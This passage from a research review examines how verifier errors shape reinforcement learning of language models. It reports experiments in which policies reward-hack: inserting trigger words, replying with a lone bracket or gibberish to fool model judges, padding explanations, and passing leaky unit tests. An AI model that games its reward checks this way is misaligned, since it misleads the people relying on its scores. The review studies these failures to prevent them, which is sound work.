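| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
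| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The theory also predicts that when J is positive, noise slows training but the run eventually reaches the same accuracy as a clean run. The experiment can't confirm this, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. The prediction assumes that training doesn't penalize moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, and longer training doesn't close the gap.

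If accuracy on the training problems fell as it did on the validation problems, average training reward in the last row rose only from about 0.587 to 0.600. When J is slightly negative, a model can therefore lose almost all its ability while its reward curve looks nearly flat.

In this experiment's two rows with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. This may be because, in theory, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, and σ is small when the verifier accepts few responses. At 12.8% accuracy, J/σ is 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. Using groups of eight narrows this difference, because with false negatives alone, nearly three quarters of the groups contain no accepted response and produce no update.

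How random errors are grouped also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, and sometimes inverted every verdict in a group. With 20% of groups inverted, validation reward stayed within 1 point of clean training, and with 30% it was 2 points lower. The confidence intervals are wide, and the interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

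Inverting every verdict in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability *f*, the expected advantages are (1 − 2*f*) times the clean ones, so they keep their sign if *f* is below one half. Flipping individual verdicts can do more damage. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, inverting the whole group leaves their rewards equal and produces no update, but flipping one verdict gives that correct rollout an advantage of −2.65. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, flipping individual verdicts at a rate of 10% lowered the best validation reward from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for inverted groups, although only two runs used individual flips.

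Real verifiers' errors cluster within groups. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored about 25,000 groups of eight responses from a small Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors in a group. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight verdicts with this correlation carry as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7 independent ones. Averaging over a group therefore removes much less verifier error than it would if the errors were independent. Some of the correlation may come from differences between questions, since a verifier that errs more on hard questions produces clusters even if its errors on each question are independent. We also can't tell from the correlation whether training will make the errors more common.

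### A model with two behaviours

The theory based on J treats all wrong responses alike, which is where it fails for systematic errors. Suppose a share *s* of rollouts uses an exploit, a behaviour that the verifier accepts at rate *a*. The other rollouts are honest attempts, which it accepts at rate *p*. In a simple model of training, each step multiplies the odds of the exploit by a constant:

$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}}=\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}\,e^{\eta(a-p)}$$

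The exploit spreads if it earns more reward than an honest attempt and dies out if it earns less. If η(*a* − *p*) = 0.05 and 1% of rollouts use the exploit at first, the odds that a rollout uses it start at 1/99 and reach 1, or half of all rollouts, after ln(99)/0.05 ≈ 92 steps.

The next table applies the model, with η = 0.1, to an exploit that is never correct but always accepted (*a* = 1). Honest attempts are correct half the time (*p* = 0.5), and the verifier scores them without error.

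| Step | Exploit's share | Training reward | True accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 11% | 55.5% | 44.5% | 19.8% |
| 92 | 50% | 75.1% | 24.9% | 66.8% |
| 150 | 95% | 97.4% | 2.6% | 97.3% |

Accuracy falls almost to zero even though the verifier looks excellent at step 0, with J = 0.98. J also stays positive at every step, so the theory of random errors predicts learning throughout. J averages over all wrong responses, but this verifier accepts one kind every time and rejects the rest, and training makes the accepted kind more common.

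This simplified model has only two behaviours, assumes unlimited rollouts, and omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It also keeps *p* fixed, although training on honest attempts usually improves them. If *p* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the push towards the exploit would shrink to a fifth, and if *p* overtook *a*, the exploit would decline. The exploit's growth therefore depends largely on whether the policy learns the task before the exploit becomes common.

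The constant multiplier is another simplification. Rad and colleagues derive this kind of rule for an update that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. In their equations for plain GRPO, a behaviour's growth also depends on how often the policy samples it, so rare behaviours grow more slowly. If each behaviour had its own parameter, the same push of 0.05 would take about 1,080 steps, rather than 92, to raise an exploit from 1% to 50%. Real policies share parameters between behaviours, so neither figure is a forecast.

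### Injecting errors into decimal sums

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic verifier errors on the decimal sums from the start of this report. They trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Arithmetic can be scored exactly, so they could add one fault at a time to a perfect verifier and measure its effect on true accuracy.

Some of the faulty verifiers flipped verdicts at random. Others rejected correct answers that used a certain format, such as the typesetting code that opens a displayed equation. Some accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one, and others accepted any response that contained a chosen word. After training, the models answered 500 new sums, 16 times each.

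| Verifier's fault | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a displayed equation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the key | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
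| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues classify the random errors and the false negatives as delays. That understates the harm to OLMo, which finished 13.5 points below the clean run when the verifier rejected half its correct answers. The systematic format error did less harm because the policy could avoid it by writing its correct answers in another format.

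A verifier that rejected every correct answer in English delayed training but didn't stop it. At first it gave almost no reward, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo kept writing in English and inserted repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models found ways around the false negatives, but if a verifier rejects every answer to one kind of question, the policy can't learn to answer those questions from its reward.

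Accepting near misses led to a plateau. By about step 50, the verifier accepted almost every wrong answer the policy produced, so nearly all the rollouts in each group earned the same reward and GRPO had little to learn from. The policy kept part of its skill because it still had to calculate roughly the right number. Accepting errors on only one side of the correct answer led to worse results than accepting them on both sides, even though the one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. A one-sided fault rewards the policy for consistently overestimating or consistently underestimating.

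The two words had very different effects because each led to a different way of answering. The policy trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly worked through the sum as usual. The policy trained with "python" wrote code and made up the output, giving −33.0534 for the sum whose answer is 79.637.

Sampling 16 responses to each question distinguishes the plateau from the collapse. After training with "Certainly", Qwen produced at least one correct answer to 90.0% of the sums, compared with 91.0% after clean training and 86.2% before training. It could still solve the problems but had stopped becoming more reliable. After training with "python", it produced at least one correct answer to only 4.0% of the sums, so it had almost stopped producing correct answers.

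The pattern held in three runs with different random seeds and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B, but not for every starting policy. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier fault involving that word had no effect on it. Near-miss acceptance, which made the base models plateau, made this model collapse at almost every tolerance.

### Why one word is worse than another

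Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between triggers with two quantities, both measured before training. One is how often the policy already produces the trigger. The other is conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the responses that contain it:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A_i^*$$

*S*ₜ is the set of responses containing the trigger *t*, and *A*ᵢ\* is the advantage that response *i* would receive from an exact scorer. In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong rollout therefore has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while a trigger that appears only in wrong rollouts has −0.58.

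To test the explanation, they trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
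| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with positive conditional advantage spread along with correct work and led to a plateau. A frequent phrase with negative conditional advantage, "reason step by", caused collapse, as the policy learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering. A rarer phrase with negative conditional advantage faded and did little harm.

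The last result is surprising because the verifier accepted every response containing "let me verify". The policy probably learned the task first. When the phrase is rare, most of the early reward goes to correct responses without it. As responses without the phrase succeed more often, the gap *a* − *p* closes, and the phrase disappears before it can become common.

Egashira and colleagues also tried verifiers that accepted the trigger only part of the time. When "python" earned reward in 80% of cases, training was badly delayed but didn't fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word and learned almost as well as with a clean verifier. The model with two behaviours gives a simpler explanation than Gupta and Joshi's. Honest attempts can overtake the trigger once their success rate exceeds its acceptance rate *a*, and they take longer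 to reach 80% than 50%. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the lack of exploitation to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be the reason, because conditional advantage uses only true rewards and stays the same however often the verifier errs.

Conditional advantage is useful for explaining a collapse but harder to use as a warning, because computing it requires an exact scorer and a known trigger.

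### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues derive the point at which accepted errors begin to reduce true accuracy, again assuming that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Let *v* be the probability that it accepts a response, and *h* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. True accuracy is then *v*(1 − *h*). While reward is rising, accuracy falls if

$$v\,\dot h>(1-h)\,\dot v$$

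The left side is the accuracy lost as a larger share of accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained as the verifier accepts more responses. For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 62% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 30% to 35%, the reward rises but accuracy falls from 42% to 40.3%.

They also derive when the wrong share grows. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the average directions in parameter space that make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more probable. In the limit of very small, exact gradient steps, *h* grows if

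$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+h\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The first term is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. This could happen if correct responses and accepted errors share a format but the errors need less work. The term can also be negative, which counteracts the growth of errors. The second term is never negative and grows with *h*, because errors that earn more of the reward have more influence on the next update.

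In simulations, the outcome depended on how common the errors were at the start. When errors made up 10% of accepted responses, both reward and accuracy rose. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Early in the 30% run, even someone with an exact scorer would have thought training was succeeding.

Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a correct ending and a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the verifier accepts and 40% wrong responses that it rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The exploit was unusually easy in this experiment,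 because the model had already been fine-tuned on it and only had to copy the hint.

### Which exploit comes first

When a verifier has several weaknesses, the one that looks most serious may never affect training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which weakness a policy will exploit first from "exposure", the expected number of rewards an exploit earns per step at the start of training. With the 256 rollouts per step used in the paper's runs, an exploit that appears in 4% of responses and fools the verifier 25% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 2.56. One that appears in 0.3% of responses and fools the verifier 90% of the time has an exposure of only 0.69.

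They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with another language model as the verifier. Before this training, they fine-tuned the policy to occasionally give 14 kinds of empty or deceptive response, such as a single bracket or a bare claim to be correct. An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The exploit most likely to fool the verifier took hold first in only six of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often did so in only two.

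Lyu and colleagues also ran six tests, each with two exploits chosen so that the prediction from exposure differed from one of the simpler predictions. The exposure prediction was correct in all six. Exposure was only slightly better than the false-positive rate alone at predicting whether an exploit would take hold at all, scoring 0.974 against 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

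Halving an exploit's exposure roughly doubled the time it took to appear. This fits the version of the two-behaviour model in which rare behaviours grow more slowly. If the multiplier were constant at e^0.05 per step, halving the starting frequency would delay the exploit by only about 14 steps.

All the exploitation happened on hard questions. Early in training, the verifiers accepted only about a fifth of responses to these questions, so an accepted exploit received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted about two thirds of responses to easy questions, where the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. In the two-behaviour model, *p* is higher on easy questions, so there is less to gain from an exploit.

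Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once most responses in each group use that exploit, another can replace it if the verifier accepts the other one more often and the policy still sometimes produces it. This happened in several runs.

These results depended on the fine-tuning. Before it, only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 categories, and runs without it showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The method also covers only known exploits, so it could miss others that a policy finds.

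### The same mistake on many questions

An exploit can become more or less common because of updates on other questions. The preference for option A spread this way, as updates on questions where A was correct strengthened it and updates on the rest weakened it. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows the same process for verifier errors in a tiny model trained on 64 single-digit multiplications.

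Li and colleagues used a verifier that accepted the correct product and one wrong answer for each question. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. The number of wrong answers accepted per question stayed the same, so the verifier's error rate on a fixed set of answers did not change.

| Questions that accept the same wrong answer | Wrong share of accepted answers after training | True accuracy |
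|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| All 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Before training, the wrong share was 12.8%. Training suppressed an error that the verifier accepted on only one question, because the verifier penalized the same answer on the other 63. This suppression disappeared when the verifier accepted the answer on every question.

In a simplified analysis, updates on other questions help an error spread if

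$$u_{\text{eff}}>\bar V$$

Here $\bar V$ is the verifier's average acceptance rate. Among the questions on which the model might give the wrong answer, $u_{\text{eff}}$ is the weighted share on which the verifier accepts it. A question gets more weight if the model is likely to give that answer there and if updates on that question carry over strongly. As training raises $\bar V$, the condition becomes harder to meet, so an error can become more common early in training and less common later.

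When each question had its own copy of the model, amplification no longer depended on how many questions shared the error. This is good evidence that shared parameters caused the dependence. The amount of amplification is less certain. In the runs where all 64 questions shared the error, the share of wrong answers ended between 2% and 56%, with a median below the starting value. Amplification was strong with a larger learning rate or with ordinary GRPO using sampled responses.

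Removing one wrong answer that the verifier accepted for every question led to higher accuracy than removing an equal number of separate errors, one per question. The difference was 8 points at the standard learning rate and 38 points at a larger one.

Test suites for code often have the scattered kind of error, since a wrong program usually passes the weak tests of only one task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that such errors inflated training reward by 8.37 points, while held-out accuracy ended only 0.20 points below that of a run with stronger tests. The errors were systematic, but training didn't amplify them, as the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow over 400 steps. Unlike in the multiplication experiment, training didn't suppress the errors either.

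### Is noise harmless or destructive?

Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier "good enough", while Zhu and Kang (2026) conclude nearly the opposite in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In their review, Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two by pointing out that they concern different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, with new flips each time a question came up. Zhu and Kang trained on wrong answer keys, so the same mistake was rewarded every time.

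Some earlier evidence for tolerance of wrong answer keys was also flawed. Zhu and Kang found that a dataset said to contain only wrong keys included many correct ones. Gupta and Joshi put the share of correct keys at 16.4%. When the keys were actually wrong, models scored 8–10% lower on mathematics than models trained on clean data. In a task that involved turning questions into database queries, human annotation errors lowered scores by 5–12%.

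The two sides' results differ less than their descriptions suggest. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with inverted rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. One side describes that loss of nearly 4 points as tolerance, while the other describes a loss of about 9 points on the same benchmark, from making every answer key wrong, as destruction. When 50% of rewards were inverted, however, the policy learned nothing.

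Entirely wrong keys can do less harm than half-inverted rewards because they lead the verifier to reward few responses. With a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct response and every wrong response that doesn't match the key. On such a question, ρ⁻ = 1 and J = −ρ⁺, which is close to zero if the policy seldom gives the matching answer. Inverting the reward makes J = −1 instead. With wrong keys, the policy can also still learn to finish its responses and format its answers, as it did when Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable answer.

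Gupta and Joshi conclude from the whole set of studies that the structure of an error determines the kind of outcome, while its rate affects how large the damage is. Random errors usually slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger either reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect.

Random errors sometimes do serious harm. In one study they lowered scores by up to 30.7 points, in runs with a fixed number of passes, a penalty for moving away from the original model, and no cap on the size of updates. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were inverted, although J = 0.4 should only slow learning. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen models. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy, 44 used one.

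## What have policies exploited in real verifiers?

Experimenters planted most of the harmful errors described so far. Verifiers used in practice also have errors, and policies have exploited some but not others. A verifier's error rate on a fixed set of responses is a poor predictor of which errors policies will exploit. One mathematics checker was wrong about only 2% of the answers it accepted, yet a policy trained with it ended up replying with single brackets. About 15% of the programs that a popular set of coding tests accepted failed more thorough tests, but these errors did almost no measurable harm.

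### Rule-based mathematics checkers

A rule-based checker compares the final answer with the answer key as text, as a number or as an algebraic expression. When it makes a mistake, it usually rejects a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, counted such errors without asking anyone to judge responses. The method rewrites a stored answer in a way that can't change its meaning, such as adding a space, and gives the checker both versions, so every rejection must be an error. Xin applied the method to 4,990 answers and four checker configurations.

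| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Share of failures involving spaces or punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 50% |
| Three-step comparison (text, number, algebra) | 87.3% | 18% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 93% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 74% |

Math-Verify, a library from Hugging Face, by default reads LaTeX, the typesetting language that models usually use for mathematics. With that setting, it accepted some expressions but rejected the same expressions followed by a full stop. Without the failures over spaces and punctuation, it would have accepted about 98.6% of the rewrites. The three-step checker never rejected a rewrite it could read. Its failures were crashes, which have the same effect as rejections if the training program gives no reward for a crash.

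These percentages don't predict error rates in training, because real responses contain some kinds of rewrite more often than others. For example, a full stop after a boxed answer usually falls outside the box. Xin also scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it claims to handle, so the four sets of rewrites differ somewhat.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on real responses, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. When the checkers graded a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 99% or more of the answers each one accepted were correct. However, they accepted only 78% to 95% of the correct answers on four math datasets, and 35% to 58% on general science questions. One rejected answer gave 45° where the key had π/4.

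The checkers also missed more correct answers when stronger models wrote the responses, which can hide progress. Suppose a policy's accuracy rises from 60% to 65% while the share of correct answers that the checker recognizes falls from 95% to 88%. If the checker accepts no wrong answers, training reward stays at about 57%.

Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of these rejections by training Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. The model's average score over six benchmarks reached 55.0% with a rule-based checker and 57.3% when a small language model reconsidered the answers that the rules rejected. With the rules alone, training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score. Some policies also learn to avoid the rejections. Gupta and Joshi mention one that began adding boxes to its answers to satisfy Math-Verify.

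Rule-based checkers occasionally accept wrong answers too. The three-step checker in Xin's audit treats numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It therefore accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer below that. Xin didn't train a model with it, but this fault looks hard to exploit because a policy has to get about four digits right before the tolerance helps. Egashira and colleagues' near-miss verifier had a tolerance a thousand times wider.

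Other false positives come from parsing errors. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that could drop the exponent from a². The checker rejects a correct answer if it drops the exponent only from the response, but treats a and a² as the same answer if it drops the exponent from both the response and the key.

### Mathematics checkers that are language models

A language model can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. Huang and colleagues used one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. On a fixed set of such answers, it accepted 49% of the correct ones, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. Fine-tuning it on about 20,000 verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's raised these figures to 62% and 73%.

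The more accurate verifier gave worse results in training. The table compares it with the rule-based checker on three sets of training questions. The last column gives the approximate step at which training reward diverged upward from the score GPT-4o gave to responses to training questions.

| Training questions | Test | Rules only | Rules and fine-tuned verifier | Reward leaves reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
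| DeepScaleR | six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0% | 55.6% | step 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | six mathematics benchmarks | 58.7% | 55.5% | step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.4% | 35.9% | step 200 |

In the DeepScaleR run, training reward surged at about step 450, and GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end. The policy had begun to reply with a single character, such as "{", or with long meaningless text. Benchmark accuracy also collapsed, but the table doesn't show this because it reports the best checkpoint of each run. The original model, used in the same way without fine-tuning, gave the 57.3% mentioned above and showed no sign of exploitation.

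To find out why, Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of empty or deceptive reply on 471 problems. Neither the original verifier nor the fine-tuned one was clearly more vulnerable. Fine-tuning raised acceptance of empty symbols only from 23.6% to 29.5%, and it cut acceptance of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, although gibberish was one of the two main exploits. The researchers suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original verifier.

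Lyu and colleagues offer a better explanation. Averages over a kind of reply hide large differences between individual strings, and a policy needs only one string that works. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, and the original on 13%. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against each verifier on hard questions, the policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one. The policy that exploited the original had only 1.5 billion parameters, so this doesn't take a strong model. But it had already learned such replies in fine-tuning, which made exploitation easier.

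The size of a run probably also matters. Before that fine-tuning, Lyu and colleagues measured a rate of about one response in 9,000, which would have produced only about eight such replies in a 300-step run. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 rollouts per step, 32 times as many, so the same rate would have produced about 400 in 450 steps. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, an exploit took hold after the verifier had rewarded it between 234 and 804 times. The comparison is rough because the policies differ, but it shows how a reply that is almost absent from a sample taken before training can matter in a large run.

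Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers that give a verdict directly instead of reasoning first. They trained with one of these, xVerify-3B, as the second checker. Training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition was still rising at the end. They argue that deceptive text can steer a verifier's written reasoning, and that a direct verdict prevents this. The run doesn't show that the direct verdict was the cause, because xVerify-3B also accepted very few deceptive replies, at most 1.1% of any of the main kinds. Qwen2.5-72B, which writes out its reasoning, accepted at most 1.3%. A low acceptance rate may be enough to prevent exploitation, whatever the format of the verdict.

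Other model judges have the same weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges used to give reward can accept replies with no content. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten training runs on MATH with one yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty replies.

### Unit tests

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. When they err, they usually accept a wrong program, because a program can pass a few tests and still fail on untested inputs. Zhang ran a preregistered experiment on how this affects training, fixing the main comparison and the criterion for harm before the data existed.

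The experiment used 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. One set of runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task. The other used roughly a hundred extra tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct), the five random seeds and the 400 training steps. Zhang scored every trained model with the extra tests on 292 held-out tasks.

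The weak tests inflated training reward by 8.37 points, but the 0.20-point loss on held-out tasks is too small to distinguish from zero. Its 90% interval runs from a gain of 0.42 points to a loss of 0.74. Zhang had chosen 1.5 points as the smallest loss that would count as harm. Five runs per condition can't reliably detect a smaller loss, so one could still exist.

Zhang also checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. Many of the others failed because of a defect in the extra tests, an input that the task didn't allow, or a time limit. The estimate fell from 69% as the audit identified more of these cases. The reward gap therefore partly reflects errors in the stronger tests, but the weak tests also rewarded many programs with real bugs.

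This inflated the measurement without teaching the policy to exploit the tests. Suppose 15% of accepted programs are wrong throughout a run. If reward rises from 50% to 60%, true accuracy rises from 42.5% to 51%. The reward is too high at every step, but the policy is still improving. If the policy were learning to exploit the tests, the percentage of accepted programs that are wrong would grow and could account for the whole rise in reward.

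In Zhang's runs, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to count as growth. The errors also predated training. Among wrong programs that passed the original tests, those from untrained models gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as those from trained models for 9 of 11 recurring mistakes. On the task with the most persistent error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't settled on a single wrong program that passed the tests.

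Because the errors existed before training, a simple audit could find them. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrongly rewarded programs in training. On tasks the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

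Training still put some pressure on the policy to write wrong programs. In 11.9% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so the entire positive update reinforced wrong programs. This pressure probably had little effect because a bug that one task's tests miss is rarely useful on another task.

The result held in two other small models, where the wrong share stayed flat or declined. New 800-step runs of those models also showed no growth, although a slow increase in one of them could have gone unnoticed. The average may still hide damage on some tasks, but the evidence for this is weak. On leaky held-out tasks, the Qwen model trained with weak tests did 1.6 points worse, but a DeepSeek model did 1.4 points better. Larger software tasks also have leaky tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a program that searches for loopholes got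 a known-wrong patch accepted on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They found no training experiments on such tasks.

### Judges that apply a rubric

Many questions have no single correct answer. For each of these, developers write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A rubric for a medical question might include giving the right dose and saying when to see a doctor. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

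Training with a rubric can fail because the judge misapplies it or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three stronger models that were not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the results with the same rubrics. The panel can make mistakes, but it agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

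Before training, the weak judge gave credit that the panel's majority refused in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical criteria and 19.8% of those on science criteria. The strong judge did so in 4.8% and 5.5%. Every 25 steps during training, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check. They define the exploitation rate as the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

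| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

The exploitation rate can rise without any increase in false credits. If each interval brings 40 false credits while genuine ones fall from 60 to 20, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. The two reward curves are therefore better evidence of exploitation. The weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's reward levelled off, so the later gains came from criteria that the panel didn't think the responses met. With the strong judge, the two curves stayed close together.

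Results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, are consistent with this. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 at the last checkpoint and was still improving. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

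The false credits came from ordinary grading mistakes. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a response that met only part of a criterion, such as giving a drug's dose but not how often to take it. In 35%, it credited something the response had implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. The policy wrote more answers that came close to meeting a criterion, and apparently found no special phrase that fooled the judge.

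To look for faults in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model before and after training with the strong judge, both with the rubric and without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

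A more accurate judge can't correct this, because the judge is already applying the rubric as written. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content, so the easiest way to score better is to include more. During training, responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics' imbalance could explain this, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test that by training with a rebalanced rubric. Overall quality still fell with the strong judge, but by less than half as much as with the weak one.

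### Checkers that score the reasons

A process checker scores how a response reaches its answer. Such checkers are hard to test because there is rarely an exact standard for good reasoning. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task with an exact standard. A list of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool it wants to use and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features settle each decision. The policy explains a decision by naming the features behind it, and its true score is high if it names all the features that matter and no others.

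One common substitute for this exact score asks only whether the named features are sufficient to determine the decision. Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that names those three is sufficient, but so is one that names them along with five irrelevant ones. The exact scorer would give the first explanation 1. For the second, precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the score is

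$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.375\times 1}{0.375+1}\approx 0.55$$

A sufficiency checker gives both the full score, so a policy that is unsure which features matter does best by naming more of them.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with this checker and several others, while the exact scorer recorded the true score of every rollout. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where a table cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

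| What the checker rewards | Features named, start → end | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reasons | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficient reasons | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Every necessary feature, ignoring extras | 6.1 → 7.4 | 0.692 |
| The correct decision only | 6.2 → 4.6 | 0.714 |
| Exact reasons, with 15% of features misread at random | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 | 0.678, 0.648 |
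| Exact reasons under an outdated set of rules | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 | 0.875, 0.840 |

In the first run with the sufficiency checker, the checker's score reached 0.940 on held-out cases while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy padded its explanations with irrelevant features, which the checker ignored. It did the same with the other checker that ignored extra features.

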